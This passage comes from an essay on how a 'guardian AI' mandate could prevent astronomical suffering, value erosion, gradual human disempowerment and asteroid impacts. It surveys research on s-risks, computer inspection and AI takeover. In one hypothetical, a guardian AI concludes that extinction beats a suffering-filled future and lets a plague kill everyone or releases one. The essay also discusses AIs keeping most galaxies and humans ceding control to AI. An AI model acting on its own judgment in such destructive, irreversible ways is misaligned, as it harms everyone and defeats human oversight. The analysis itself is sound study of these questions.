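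The mandate would therefore need to list what people may make permanent, and whoever wrote the list would have to decide which moral beliefs to include. MacAskill warns that even a world that began by committing only to a few minimal moral norms could end up locking in much more.

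## Suffering on a vast scale and what stopping it requires

A rule that only keeps decisions reversible could protect digital minds (minds that run on computers) as poorly as it protects animals. Digital minds would be the victims of many suffering risks, or s-risks, some of which could happen in a free and prosperous civilisation.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one whose outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a trillion of them lived in torment, there would be ten trillion victims, about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

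The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead compares the suffering with the amount we should expect in the future. In a guardian AI's mandate, this would have the odd effect that the worse the AI expected the future to be, the more suffering it would take to count as significant. A fixed comparison with the past avoids this.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes:

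- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some time suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

### How it could happen

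*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a by-product of people or AIs pursuing another goal, as in factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable. "Agential" suffering is deliberate and comes from sadism, hatred, a desire for revenge, or threats made in a conflict. Natural suffering involves no powerful agent, and would be a suffering risk if, for example, wild animals were suffering on many planets.

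Sotala and Gloor explain how a superintelligence could cause incidental suffering. Evolution may have produced pain because pain is a simple way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that did not care about suffering might for the same reason build worker programs that feel pain. It might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study them and delete them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely any of this is. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses, and worries least about natural suffering because there is no sign of life elsewhere. Optimists point out that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. On one view that Sotala and Gloor discuss, people are "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became more efficient. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that any one of many routes could lead to vast suffering, so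 the overall probability may be fairly high even if each route is unlikely. That depends on how unlikely each route is, which nobody knows. The argument justifies considering a clause on suffering in the mandate, but it does not show that vast suffering is probable.

### Whether the potential reading covers it

The potential reading covers the worst cases easily. If the future was worth 100 and an event made it worth −200, the event would destroy three times as much value as extinction would. Sotala and Gloor accept that Bostrom's definition could include such outcomes, though they complain that discussions of existential risk have mostly focused on extinction.

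Greaves's case of "short-lived astronomical suffering" is harder to classify. In this century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, who live in unrelieved torture and outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the sadist destroys as much expected value as extinction would, so this is an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, but not under a definition that also requires the loss to be permanent.

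Greaves sees a reason to require permanence. The case is unrealistic, and the catastrophes that worry researchers would make life worse for the whole of the future. She notes, however, that "permanent" has two meanings here. The loss is permanent in the sense that the value of the future, measured from the 2020s, has fallen and will never be restored, but not in the sense that the future remaining at any date after 2200 has lost value.

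Researchers can leave out an unrealistic case without hurting anyone. Leaving it out of a mandate would be riskier, because a guardian AI would have to apply the wording in circumstances that nobody foresaw. A sadist could then escape the rule by arranging for the torture to end.

The potential reading fails more clearly when a civilisation is flourishing. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, and calls this a suffering risk but not an existential risk. The victims would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one, but make up only one in ten billion of the population. If one unhappy life cancels out one happy life, the loss is far too small a fraction to count as an existential catastrophe. It would reach 50 per cent only if the AI treated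 one unhappy life as outweighing five billion happy ones.

Any test based on fractions has this problem, because enough happiness elsewhere can make any amount of suffering a small share of the total. Anyone who wants a guardian AI to prevent such an outcome should therefore add a separate clause that limits the amount of severe suffering, however good the rest of the future is.

### Looking inside private computers

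To enforce such a clause, the AI would have to know what computers were doing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Otherwise someone could create, imprison and torture minds without anyone outside noticing. Monitoring may have to extend to an AI's private thoughts, since an AI could create minds within its own and abuse them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime".

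A program that suffers might look like any other software, and its owner could copy it in seconds. Making a virus takes physical materials and equipment, and biologists can largely agree on whether it is dangerous. In one respect, finding suffering programs would be easier for the AI than finding engineered viruses, because one vial of a virus might be enough to kill everyone, while suffering on an astronomical scale would presumably take an enormous amount of computing. The AI could probably inspect only very large data centres, at least until computing became much cheaper, but it would have to understand nearly everything they ran.

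Bostrom and Shulman suggest protecting privacy with a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so everyone could check how it worked. The inspector would keep legitimate secrets from leaking, but the guardian AI would still decide what counted as a crime. They also warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide, so the AI might have to restrict encryption in large data centres.

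The guardian AI might itself commit mind crime. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, points out that the best model of a person may be another person, so an AI that tries to predict people may create conscious minds. The potential reading requires long forecasts, which would give a guardian AI an unusually strong reason to model people in detail. Its mandate would have to limit the detail of those models, even if that made its forecasts less accurate.

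### Which systems can suffer

The AI would also need a theory of which systems are sentient, and researchers have not agreed on one. Most of their work on AI is about consciousness (having any experience at all), which a system needs in order to suffer.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 views of consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself, and asked experts which systems had them. The evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and strongly in favour of chickens being conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) obtained probabilities that current language models are conscious ranging from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending as much on which theories they favoured as on how they read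 the evidence. They caution that the range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

Opinion is just as divided. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman flatly denies that AIs feel or suffer. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) considers it unlikely that current neural networks are conscious, because of their architecture. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that we can no longer dismiss the possibility for the most advanced systems. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) doubts confident claims on either side. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey in which 67 specialists gave a median probability of 20 per cent that someone will have created digital minds by 2030.

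A superintelligent AI would know more than these researchers, but more data might not settle whether a computer can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the right computation can produce consciousness in silicon as well as in brains. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, replies that arguments for AI sentience that rely on this view assume what they need to prove, and that simulating a mind is different from copying one. A guardian AI that agreed with Bostrom and Shulman would have to inspect much of the world's computing, while one that agreed with Crane might find no conscious computers to protect.

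### Limits on minds, simulations and threats

Sotala and Gloor describe a policy they call "libertarianism regarding computations", in which the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some owners would inflict cruelty on a vast scale. The policy is very close to "otherwise leave people alone", so a guardian AI that had to prevent suffering would need to restrict what people did with their own property.

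Suffering on a vast scale might begin with the creation of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman would have regulations stop companies and governments from making minds whose lives would not be good enough. They would not always accept a mind's approval of its own creation, since its maker could design it to approve even if it was miserable. A guardian AI enforcing this rule would have to judge the quality of every digital life. If it only had to prevent astronomical suffering, it could allow many imperfect lives and intervene when someone planned to create huge numbers of wretched ones.

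Simulations would need limits too. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid creating suffering minds for entertainment but allow contented digital actors to play characters in pain. Scientific simulations are harder to judge because some might save lives. The AI could perhaps require simulations to use minds that function without suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would respond to different degrees of happiness instead of to pain. If such minds proved as useful as ones that suffer, the AI could prevent much incidental suffering without banning the work that causes it.

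Threats are a harder problem, because the mandate could encourage them. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI's goal is to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences could create suffering in order to coerce it. Someone who threatens to kill everyone usually risks dying too, but a blackmailer might need only computing time to torture simulated minds. The guardian AI could refuse every demand, but this would deter blackmailers only if they believed it would go on refusing while the minds suffered. Preventing any rival from controlling enough computing power to carry out such a threat would be safer, but it would mean deciding who may own large data centres.

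An error in the AI's goals could be even worse. Sotala and Gloor describe Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that designers avoid giving an AI a complete description of what people value, because a small change could make the AI pursue the exact opposite. An AI told to prevent suffering would have to know what suffering is, so it would have some of the information needed to cause it on a vast scale. The extinction reading is safer in this respect, because an AI that reversed it would try to kill everyone but would have no reason to torture them.

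### Farmed and wild animals

Today's factory farming would not fall under the clause, because Baumann's definition requires a suffering risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. A guardian AI could leave existing farms alone but would have to stop people from building thousands of times as many on other planets.

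The AI might then protect digital minds that may feel nothing while ignoring chickens, which very probably do feel. This looks worse under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of non-discrimination, by which two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of. The best defence is that people can still abolish factory farming themselves, and that a guardian AI with authority over every existing cruelty would no longer have a limited job. This defence is stronger here than for permanent dictatorship because the people who would have to change are free to do so, but it doesn't help the animals that die in the meantime.

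The same reasoning would keep the AI from redesigning nature on Earth, although Baumann points out that wild animals are the vast majority of sentient beings and that many suffer from hunger, disease and predators. However, he counts spreading wildlife through the universe as an incidental suffering risk, so a guardian AI might have to stop people from filling barren planets with animals, even though many of those people would regard doing so as a gift of life.

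### When saving humanity could increase suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, others win great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some win suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the likely ratio of happiness to suffering in the future, and on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

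Suppose the AI expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If 10 units of happiness make up for one of suffering, humanity's survival is well worth it. If it takes 1,000, survival is worse than extinction, and the AI would have a reason to let a plague kill everyone, or even to release one. It might also object to refuges that would help humanity recover from a collapse. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that disaster shelters could make the future worse on average if the people who rebuilt had worse values. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) points out more generally that measures against one of these risks may increase another.

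An optimist could reply that the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that happiness will probably exceed suffering, plausibly by a wide margin, but rejects the ratio of a million to one that some optimists have suggested. This reply cannot persuade someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture.

Another reply is that extinction may not prevent suffering. A hostile AI that killed everyone might build workers that suffer across the galaxy, and wild animals would remain on Earth with nobody to help them. This gives people who prioritize suffering a good reason to oppose an AI takeover, but a weaker reason to oppose a plague that left no intelligent successors.

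The most practical reply is to cooperate. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks settling space would probably increase total suffering, but recommends making such a future better without opposing other people's hopes for it. Sotala and Gloor would look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as research on giving AI systems human values, which should help with both. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that people who care most about suffering should compromise because others' values may also be legitimate and both sides will achieve more together.

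People have a reason to compromise when they need one another's help. A guardian AI that nobody could resist would not need help, so it might drop a compromise it had no other reason to keep. Those who most feared suffering and those who wanted humanity to fill the galaxy would therefore have to write their agreement into the mandate while each side still needed the other's consent. The mandate could require the AI to prevent extinction even if it expected the future to contain great suffering and, in return, to enforce a strict limit on that suffering. The first group would have to accept some risk that the limit would fail. The second would have to accept inspections of their computers, and probably a copy of the guardian AI on every ship that left the solar system.

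## The slow erosion of values and what stopping it requires

A civilisation could avoid plagues, dictatorship and mass suffering and still lose most of what people care about, if those who care less about it outcompete those who care more. This value erosion is the main example of what Bostrom called a whimper. It can happen gradually, without anyone intending it.

### Bostrom's eleven steps

Bostrom's argument is in the appendix to his 2002 paper, where he offers it as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. In outline, it runs as follows:

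1. Evolution on Earth has led from simple creatures to complex ones, but we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did. Our history is therefore weak evidence that evolution always works that way.
2. Humans are still evolving, but too slowly for us to see much of it.
3. Human evolution is slow mainly because a generation takes at least about fifteen years.
4. Machine intelligences and uploads (minds that someone has copied into a computer) could reproduce almost instantly. They could also predict which traits would win and change themselves in advance, so evolution could become much faster.
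5. The activities people value may not be the ones that pay. Anyone who spends resources on unproductive "hobbies" risks losing out to those who do not.
6. Hobbyists can lose out in relative terms, when their share of all resources shrinks, or in absolute terms, when their own possessions shrink until they die out.
7. With nearly perfect enforcement of property rights, hobbyists would lose only in relative terms. That would still be a whimper if it cost enough potential.
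8. Without such enforcement, they might die out.
9. The only remedy may be to change what selection rewards.
10. A society that did this alone would lose out to societies that did not, so the remedy may require a singleton.
11. A singleton may never form. Without one, and if selection does not happen to favour what people value, the result may be a whimper.

Most of the argument depends on the fifth step. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways it could come true. In the first, uploads hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they are outcompeted. The economy may end up rich and technologically advanced but made up entirely of cooperating modules, none of them conscious, with nobody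 to enjoy its wealth. In the second, minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, love, art and friendship no longer give them a competitive advantage.

These two outcomes fall under different readings. If nobody conscious remains, intelligent, sentient life has ended, so even a guardian AI that followed Greaves's repaired version of the extinction reading would have to prevent that outcome. Only the potential reading covers a world of conscious drudges.

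Bostrom writes that we have no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads there by default. Play evolved because it was useful, and it might survive as a costly signal of hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. He doubts that signaling would preserve play, because uploads would not reproduce sexually. An auditor could also check their qualities more efficiently, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches.

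The speed of copying makes the danger more serious. Few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although doing so would give them more descendants. Human preferences can differ this much from what selection favors partly because humans reproduce slowly. An upload population might double in days. Even if uploads spread through space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially (roughly as a fixed power of time), while their numbers could grow exponentially. Average income would then fall to subsistence level, leaving nothing for hobbies.

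### A difference of one percentage point

Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything it can and grows at 3 per cent a year. The second spends some of its income on music, friendship and long meals, and grows at 2 per cent. After *t* years the second group's share of the total is

1.02<sup>t</sup> / (1.02<sup>t</sup> + 1.03<sup>t</sup>)

| Years | First group's wealth | Second group's wealth | Second group's share |
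|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 27.4% |
| 500 | 2.6 million | 20,000 | 0.76% |

The second group's loss is relative, not absolute, because its members never become poorer. After 500 years they own less than a hundredth of the world, but they are about 20,000 times richer than when they started.

Whether the relative loss matters depends on where the first group's wealth came from. If it took nothing the second group could have had, the second group is as rich as it would have been alone, and its music is just as good. But suppose both groups eventually divide a fixed stock of unclaimed resources, such as distant stars, in proportion to their wealth. If they divide them after 500 years, the second group gets 0.76 per cent instead of half, a loss of about 98 per cent. If only that group's way of life has any value, this is an existential catastrophe even with Greaves's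 α at 90 per cent. If they divide them after 100 years, the loss is about 45 per cent, which is not an existential catastrophe even with α at 50 per cent.

The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an extreme version, in which superintelligent AIs care slightly about humanity. They give people excellent lives but keep nearly all of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies for themselves. A commenter replied that this balance would be fragile, since AIs that cared a little less would let people die out, and AIs that cared a little more would share power. If the balance held, a guardian AI that followed the potential reading would have to prevent a future that most people alive today might gladly accept.

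### The race for unclaimed stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models space colonization as a competition in which "seeds" travel to oases such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies decide for themselves, and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. He thinks property rights in unclaimed oases would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

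Eventually, the leading edge contains only colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because everyone else has fallen behind. Deaths in transit cancel out growth, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another. The colonists at the front therefore behave as if they wanted only to expand, whatever their founders wanted.

Bostrom fears that such a race would use up resources that people could have spent on better things. Hanson's model is less bleak in one respect, since it allows large amounts of unused resources to remain behind the frontier. *Space races* also points out that his colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Settlers who made very long journeys would go through few generations, and competition might lead them to adopt different strategies. Hanson (2008) later writes that the personalities that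 prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A guardian AI could provide that coordination, but perhaps only before the race began.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Something similar could happen on Earth much sooner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voters and consumers steer them deliberately, but the need for human work also keeps them in line:

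- **Economies** pay wages, which people spend on what they want. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century.
- **States** need their citizens' taxes as well as their service as officials and soldiers.
- **Cultures** need human hosts, so a set of ideas that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove these needs one by one, without any AI seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand tasks to AI because those who refused would fall behind. The losses would also reinforce one another, because companies that profited from replacing people could spend the profits on lobbying and changing public attitudes.

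Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute loss much as Bostrom does. In the relative case, people may grow richer while nearly all economic activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to survive. They count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in both cases. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. That is one person's judgement, but a guardian AI that shared it would have to deal with gradual disempowerment even if its mandate covered only extinction.

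The best evidence for the mechanism comes from states funded largely by oil revenue. They depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. This supports the claim about incentives, but it does not show that the loss would be permanent or that every country would suffer it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the paper's example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed public trust, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into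 war.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, and Rodriguez's estimates suggest that they probably would. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and calls for a network of monitors to look for dangerous thresholds, but admits that how to recognise the warning signs remains an open question.

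Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for treating technology as the driving force and people as passive. In his view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so that trends stall, split or reverse.

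The criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh does mention resistance to surveillance, but in her account it leads governments to watch people more closely. But she also allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. An automated police force could predict and stop protests, and a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind one that kept them. Resistance has often succeeded in the past, but the resisters had labour to withhold. If Jedlička is right about the next few decades, a guardian AI should protect people's means of resisting before it tries to manage the economy for them.

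### A mandate with no event to block

Kasirzadeh's scenario includes a cyberattack that a guardian AI could stop, although a world that fragile might soon suffer the same damage from another shock. The other forms of erosion may involve no such event to stop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to come downstream, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

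The usual definitions fit slow erosion badly. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", not a series of events that is bad in total, and Greaves's formula also applies to events. If 300 successive changes each remove 1 per cent of the future's remaining value, about 95 per cent of the original value is lost, yet no single change comes near α. The AI could look for an earlier point at which the whole sequence became likely, such as the launch of the first colonising ships, but there may be no such point. A mandate meant to cover erosion would therefore have to mention processes as well as events.

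The AI would also need different powers. Bostrom considers but rejects preventing ruthless competitors from ever arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random mutations in software, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine. Preventing every dangerous change might require a "fossilized world" in which nobody could experiment. Some people alive today would already happily give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them.

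He prefers to change economic incentives. The AI could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their hobbies. This would cost less than a ban because outsourcing could continue where it was most useful. The AI could also leave harmless competitors alone. Robots that felt nothing but owned property might even benefit hobbyists if they increased total wealth enough.

In the growth example, the AI could take 0.5 per cent of the first group's wealth each year from the start and give it to the second. Both groups would then grow at 2.5 per cent and stay equal. If the AI waited 500 years, it would have to take almost half of the first group's wealth to restore equality. Early action is far gentler, but the AI would have to tax people who had harmed nobody because of a forecast about their distant descendants.

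A guardian AI is better placed to do this than any government. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own as stopgaps, because companies would evade them and countries without them would pull ahead. A singleton has no rival that could pull ahead. But they also warn that a state that hands out the wealth AI creates gains economic power over its citizens. If the guardian AI handed out the wealth instead, people would depend on it.

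An AI tasked with stopping this erosion would do monitoring similar to that of a tax office and a statistics bureau. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. This would be less intrusive than searching every laboratory for plagues, but it would have no natural end, and the accompanying powers would extend to every business.

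### Whether people could keep their values anyway

The AI would not need these powers if people could protect their values themselves. One way would be to wait. Colonists who wanted happy lives could travel as fast as anyone else, claim their stars, and begin living those lives only when there was nothing left to claim. Their ships would need to carry little extra beyond the instruction to do this. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race for stars would be finite and too short for such a small handicap to matter.

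This is a strong reply to the claim that a race must eliminate every value except expansion. It requires colonists to copy their instructions faithfully and to stop racing when the time comes, which is easier to arrange for machines than for people. But it protects only those who join the race. Patient colonists would still lose whatever the others reached first, and people who wanted to live well now would have to put it off for billions of years. It also helps less in a crowded economy, where a business that postpones everything enjoyable until competition ends may never get to it.

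Property rights offer a second defence. If nobody can take what the hobbyists own, they can go on living as they like while others grow richer. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Powerful competitors might steal from them, either openly or by influencing the law.
- The hobbyists' own values might change, or they might have children who do not share them.
- Everyone might want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, but each person could leave the cost to others.

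Kulveit and colleagues add an example from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with capital and most of the other advantages, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Losing power is different, though, from losing the means to live as one chooses.

A guardian AI could address the worry about theft by enforcing property rights itself, and could extend them to resources that nobody has claimed. It might reserve a share of the stars for people who are in no hurry to claim them. Enforcement across interstellar distances looks hopeless in Hanson's model, but Bostrom suggests that a singleton could build obedience to its basic laws into every colonising ship, and delay settlement until it knew how. Enforcing property rights would be much less intrusive than permanently taxing competition. It would not stop the hobbyists' values from changing,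 but it isn't obvious that the AI should try to do that.

### Erosion or moral change

Past generations would have seen many of our values as an erosion of their own. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. A guardian AI built in 1500 to protect what people then valued might have taxed religious doubt and subsidised obedience to lords, and a mandate to protect today's values could look just as bad in 500 years.

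The AI therefore needs a way to tell erosion from moral change. It could ask whether people would have approved of a change beforehand. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for individuals, in which people who alter their own minds authorize trusted others to undo any change their earlier selves would have rejected. This seems reasonable for a person who chooses their own overseers. But applying the same test to a whole society would give each generation a veto over the next, and slaveholders could have used it to block abolition.

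Another test is whether people changed their minds or merely gave in to competition. The AI could guarantee a group's income for a time and see what its members did. If musicians who had given up playing to survive went back to it, competition had probably made them stop. But competition also spreads good values. Kulveit and colleagues report that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, so democracy might count as erosion under this test. The test would also count against the Hutterites, a religious community that Bostrom mentions, because their way of life spread largely through high birth rates, averaging nine children per woman, rather than persuasion. But a guardian AI that taxed them for this would be persecuting a religion.

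Kulveit and colleagues suggest a third approach when they argue that, even if culture shapes what people want, we can still study how it affects their welfare. This approach handles the extreme cases well, because a world with no conscious minds has no welfare and a world of exhausted workers has very little. It helps less with workers whom selection has made content with drudgery.

The safest mandate would protect people's ability to live by their values without requiring those values to survive. The AI would enforce property rights, set aside some unclaimed resources, and ensure that nobody had to give up music or friendship to stay alive. People could still persuade one another to change their values. If everyone eventually did, the AI would have to decide whether to release those resources or keep them for descendants who might want the old way of life back.

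## Asteroids and other natural hazards under the three definitions

Nobody intends an asteroid impact or the slow erosion of values. But an impact is a single event, and a guardian AI could prevent it by deflecting the asteroid, without taxing or policing anyone. The three definitions differ less over asteroids than over any threat that comes from people.

### How large an asteroid each reading covers

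A large asteroid impact endangers the whole planet because it throws enough pulverised rock into the upper atmosphere to darken and cool the Earth. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that an asteroid would have to be more than 1 km wide to wipe out humanity, and probably between 3 and 10 km. The asteroid linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 km wide.

A smaller asteroid could bring down civilisation. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) puts the rough threshold for a global catastrophe at 1.5 km. Such an impact would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Astronomers often count asteroids from 1 km upwards, and a guardian AI that followed the collapse reading could use 1 km as a cautious threshold.

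Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that 830 asteroids wider than 1 km, give or take 60, come near the Earth's orbit. They combined a large telescope survey with infrared measurements, which reveal dark asteroids, and corrected for objects the surveys missed. One of these asteroids hits the Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average. For asteroids wider than 5 km, a size within Bostrom's range for extinction, they cite 16 to 32 impacts per billion years.

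Impacts that could cause a collapse are therefore about 50 to 110 times as frequent as impacts that could cause extinction. If each large asteroid is as likely to hit the Earth as each smaller one, this ratio implies that only about 8 to 17 asteroids are wider than 5 km. The collapse reading therefore adds more than 800 objects to the AI's list.

| Width of asteroid | Number near the Earth's orbit | Average time between impacts | Chance of an impact in a century | Readings that cover it |
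|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 km | About 8 to 17 | 31 to 62 million years | About 1 in 310,000 to 620,000 | All three |
| Over 1 km | About 830 | 570,000 to 660,000 years | About 1 in 5,700 to 6,600 | Collapse and potential |
| Over 140 m | About 20,000 | About 11,000 years | About 1 in 110 | None |

The rate in the last row comes from *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025). It is approximate because only three of the five million asteroids in the paper's simulation hit the Earth, so one more or fewer would have changed the estimate by a third. Asteroids of this size can destroy a city, but a guardian AI would have to stop them only if its mandate included a separate clause on mass death.

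Even with a hundredfold increase in frequency, the AI would have to move only about one asteroid every half a million years, and it could use the same telescopes to look for both sizes.

### What astronomers have already found

Astronomers have done most of the asteroid monitoring that the collapse reading requires. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), they had found 874 asteroids wider than 1 km and had about 50 left to find, so the catalogue was about 95 per cent complete. If none of the known asteroids will hit the Earth in the next century, and the missing ones pose the average risk for asteroids of that size, the chance that a missing one will hit in that time is about 1 in 110,000.

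The catalogue of smaller asteroids is much less complete. NASA counted 11,373 wider than 140 m and estimated that about 14,000 remained to be found. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects about 76 per cent to be known after NEO Surveyor's five-year survey. NEO Surveyor is an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to look for dangerous asteroids and comets. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives a launch date no earlier than September 2027.

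A survey is also under way at the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. When the survey started, the European Space Agency (ESA) predicted in its *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) that discoveries would grow rapidly. By 16 November, ESA had 43,112 near-Earth asteroids in its database. Of these, 2,215 were on its risk list, which includes any asteroid with a calculated chance of hitting the Earth, however small.

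Astronomers have also shown that they can handle an alarming discovery. In December 2024 they found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m wide, and calculated that it might hit the Earth in December 2032. By February 2025 NASA put the chance at about 3 per cent, but further observations reduced it almost to zero by the end of the month. Such a figure normally rises before it falls. Each new observation narrows the region through which the asteroid might pass, so the Earth takes up a growing share of that region while still inside it. The chance drops sharply once the Earth is outside it.

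None of the three definitions would have required a guardian AI to act against an asteroid this small. If it had acted on the 3 per cent estimate, it would have deflected an asteroid that was going to miss Earth anyway.

### How far people can deflect one

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 m wide that circles a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the collision cut about 32 minutes, or 4.5 per cent, from Dimorphos's orbital period of about 11 hours and 55 minutes. Rock and dust flying off the surface added to the push.

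The European spacecraft Hera has since arrived to examine the damage. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that images from November 2026 show the crater extending across one entire face of Dimorphos. The asteroid is also tumbling wildly, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders are orbiting the pair. Hera was due to move closer in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior. Engineers need to know how an asteroid's structure affects the push from an impact before they can rely on this method.

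DART is still far from a defence against the asteroids that matter to a guardian AI. An asteroid 1 km wide has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos, and one 5 km wide has about 36,000 times. If their densities are similar, changing their speed by the same amount would take that many times the push. No spacecraft is on standby either, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity then had no way to deflect even the undiscovered asteroids that could destroy cities.

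Early warning makes up for some of this. An asteroid heading for the Earth's centre has to shift by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, to miss. If we ignore gravity, a push of 2 cm per second is enough ten years before the impact, while a push three months before would have to be about 80 cm per second. Sagan and Ostro note that a single push of more than about 1 m per second would break most asteroids apart. For a large asteroid they would therefore use several nuclear explosions a short distance above its surface and track its orbit after each one.

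### The deflection dilemma

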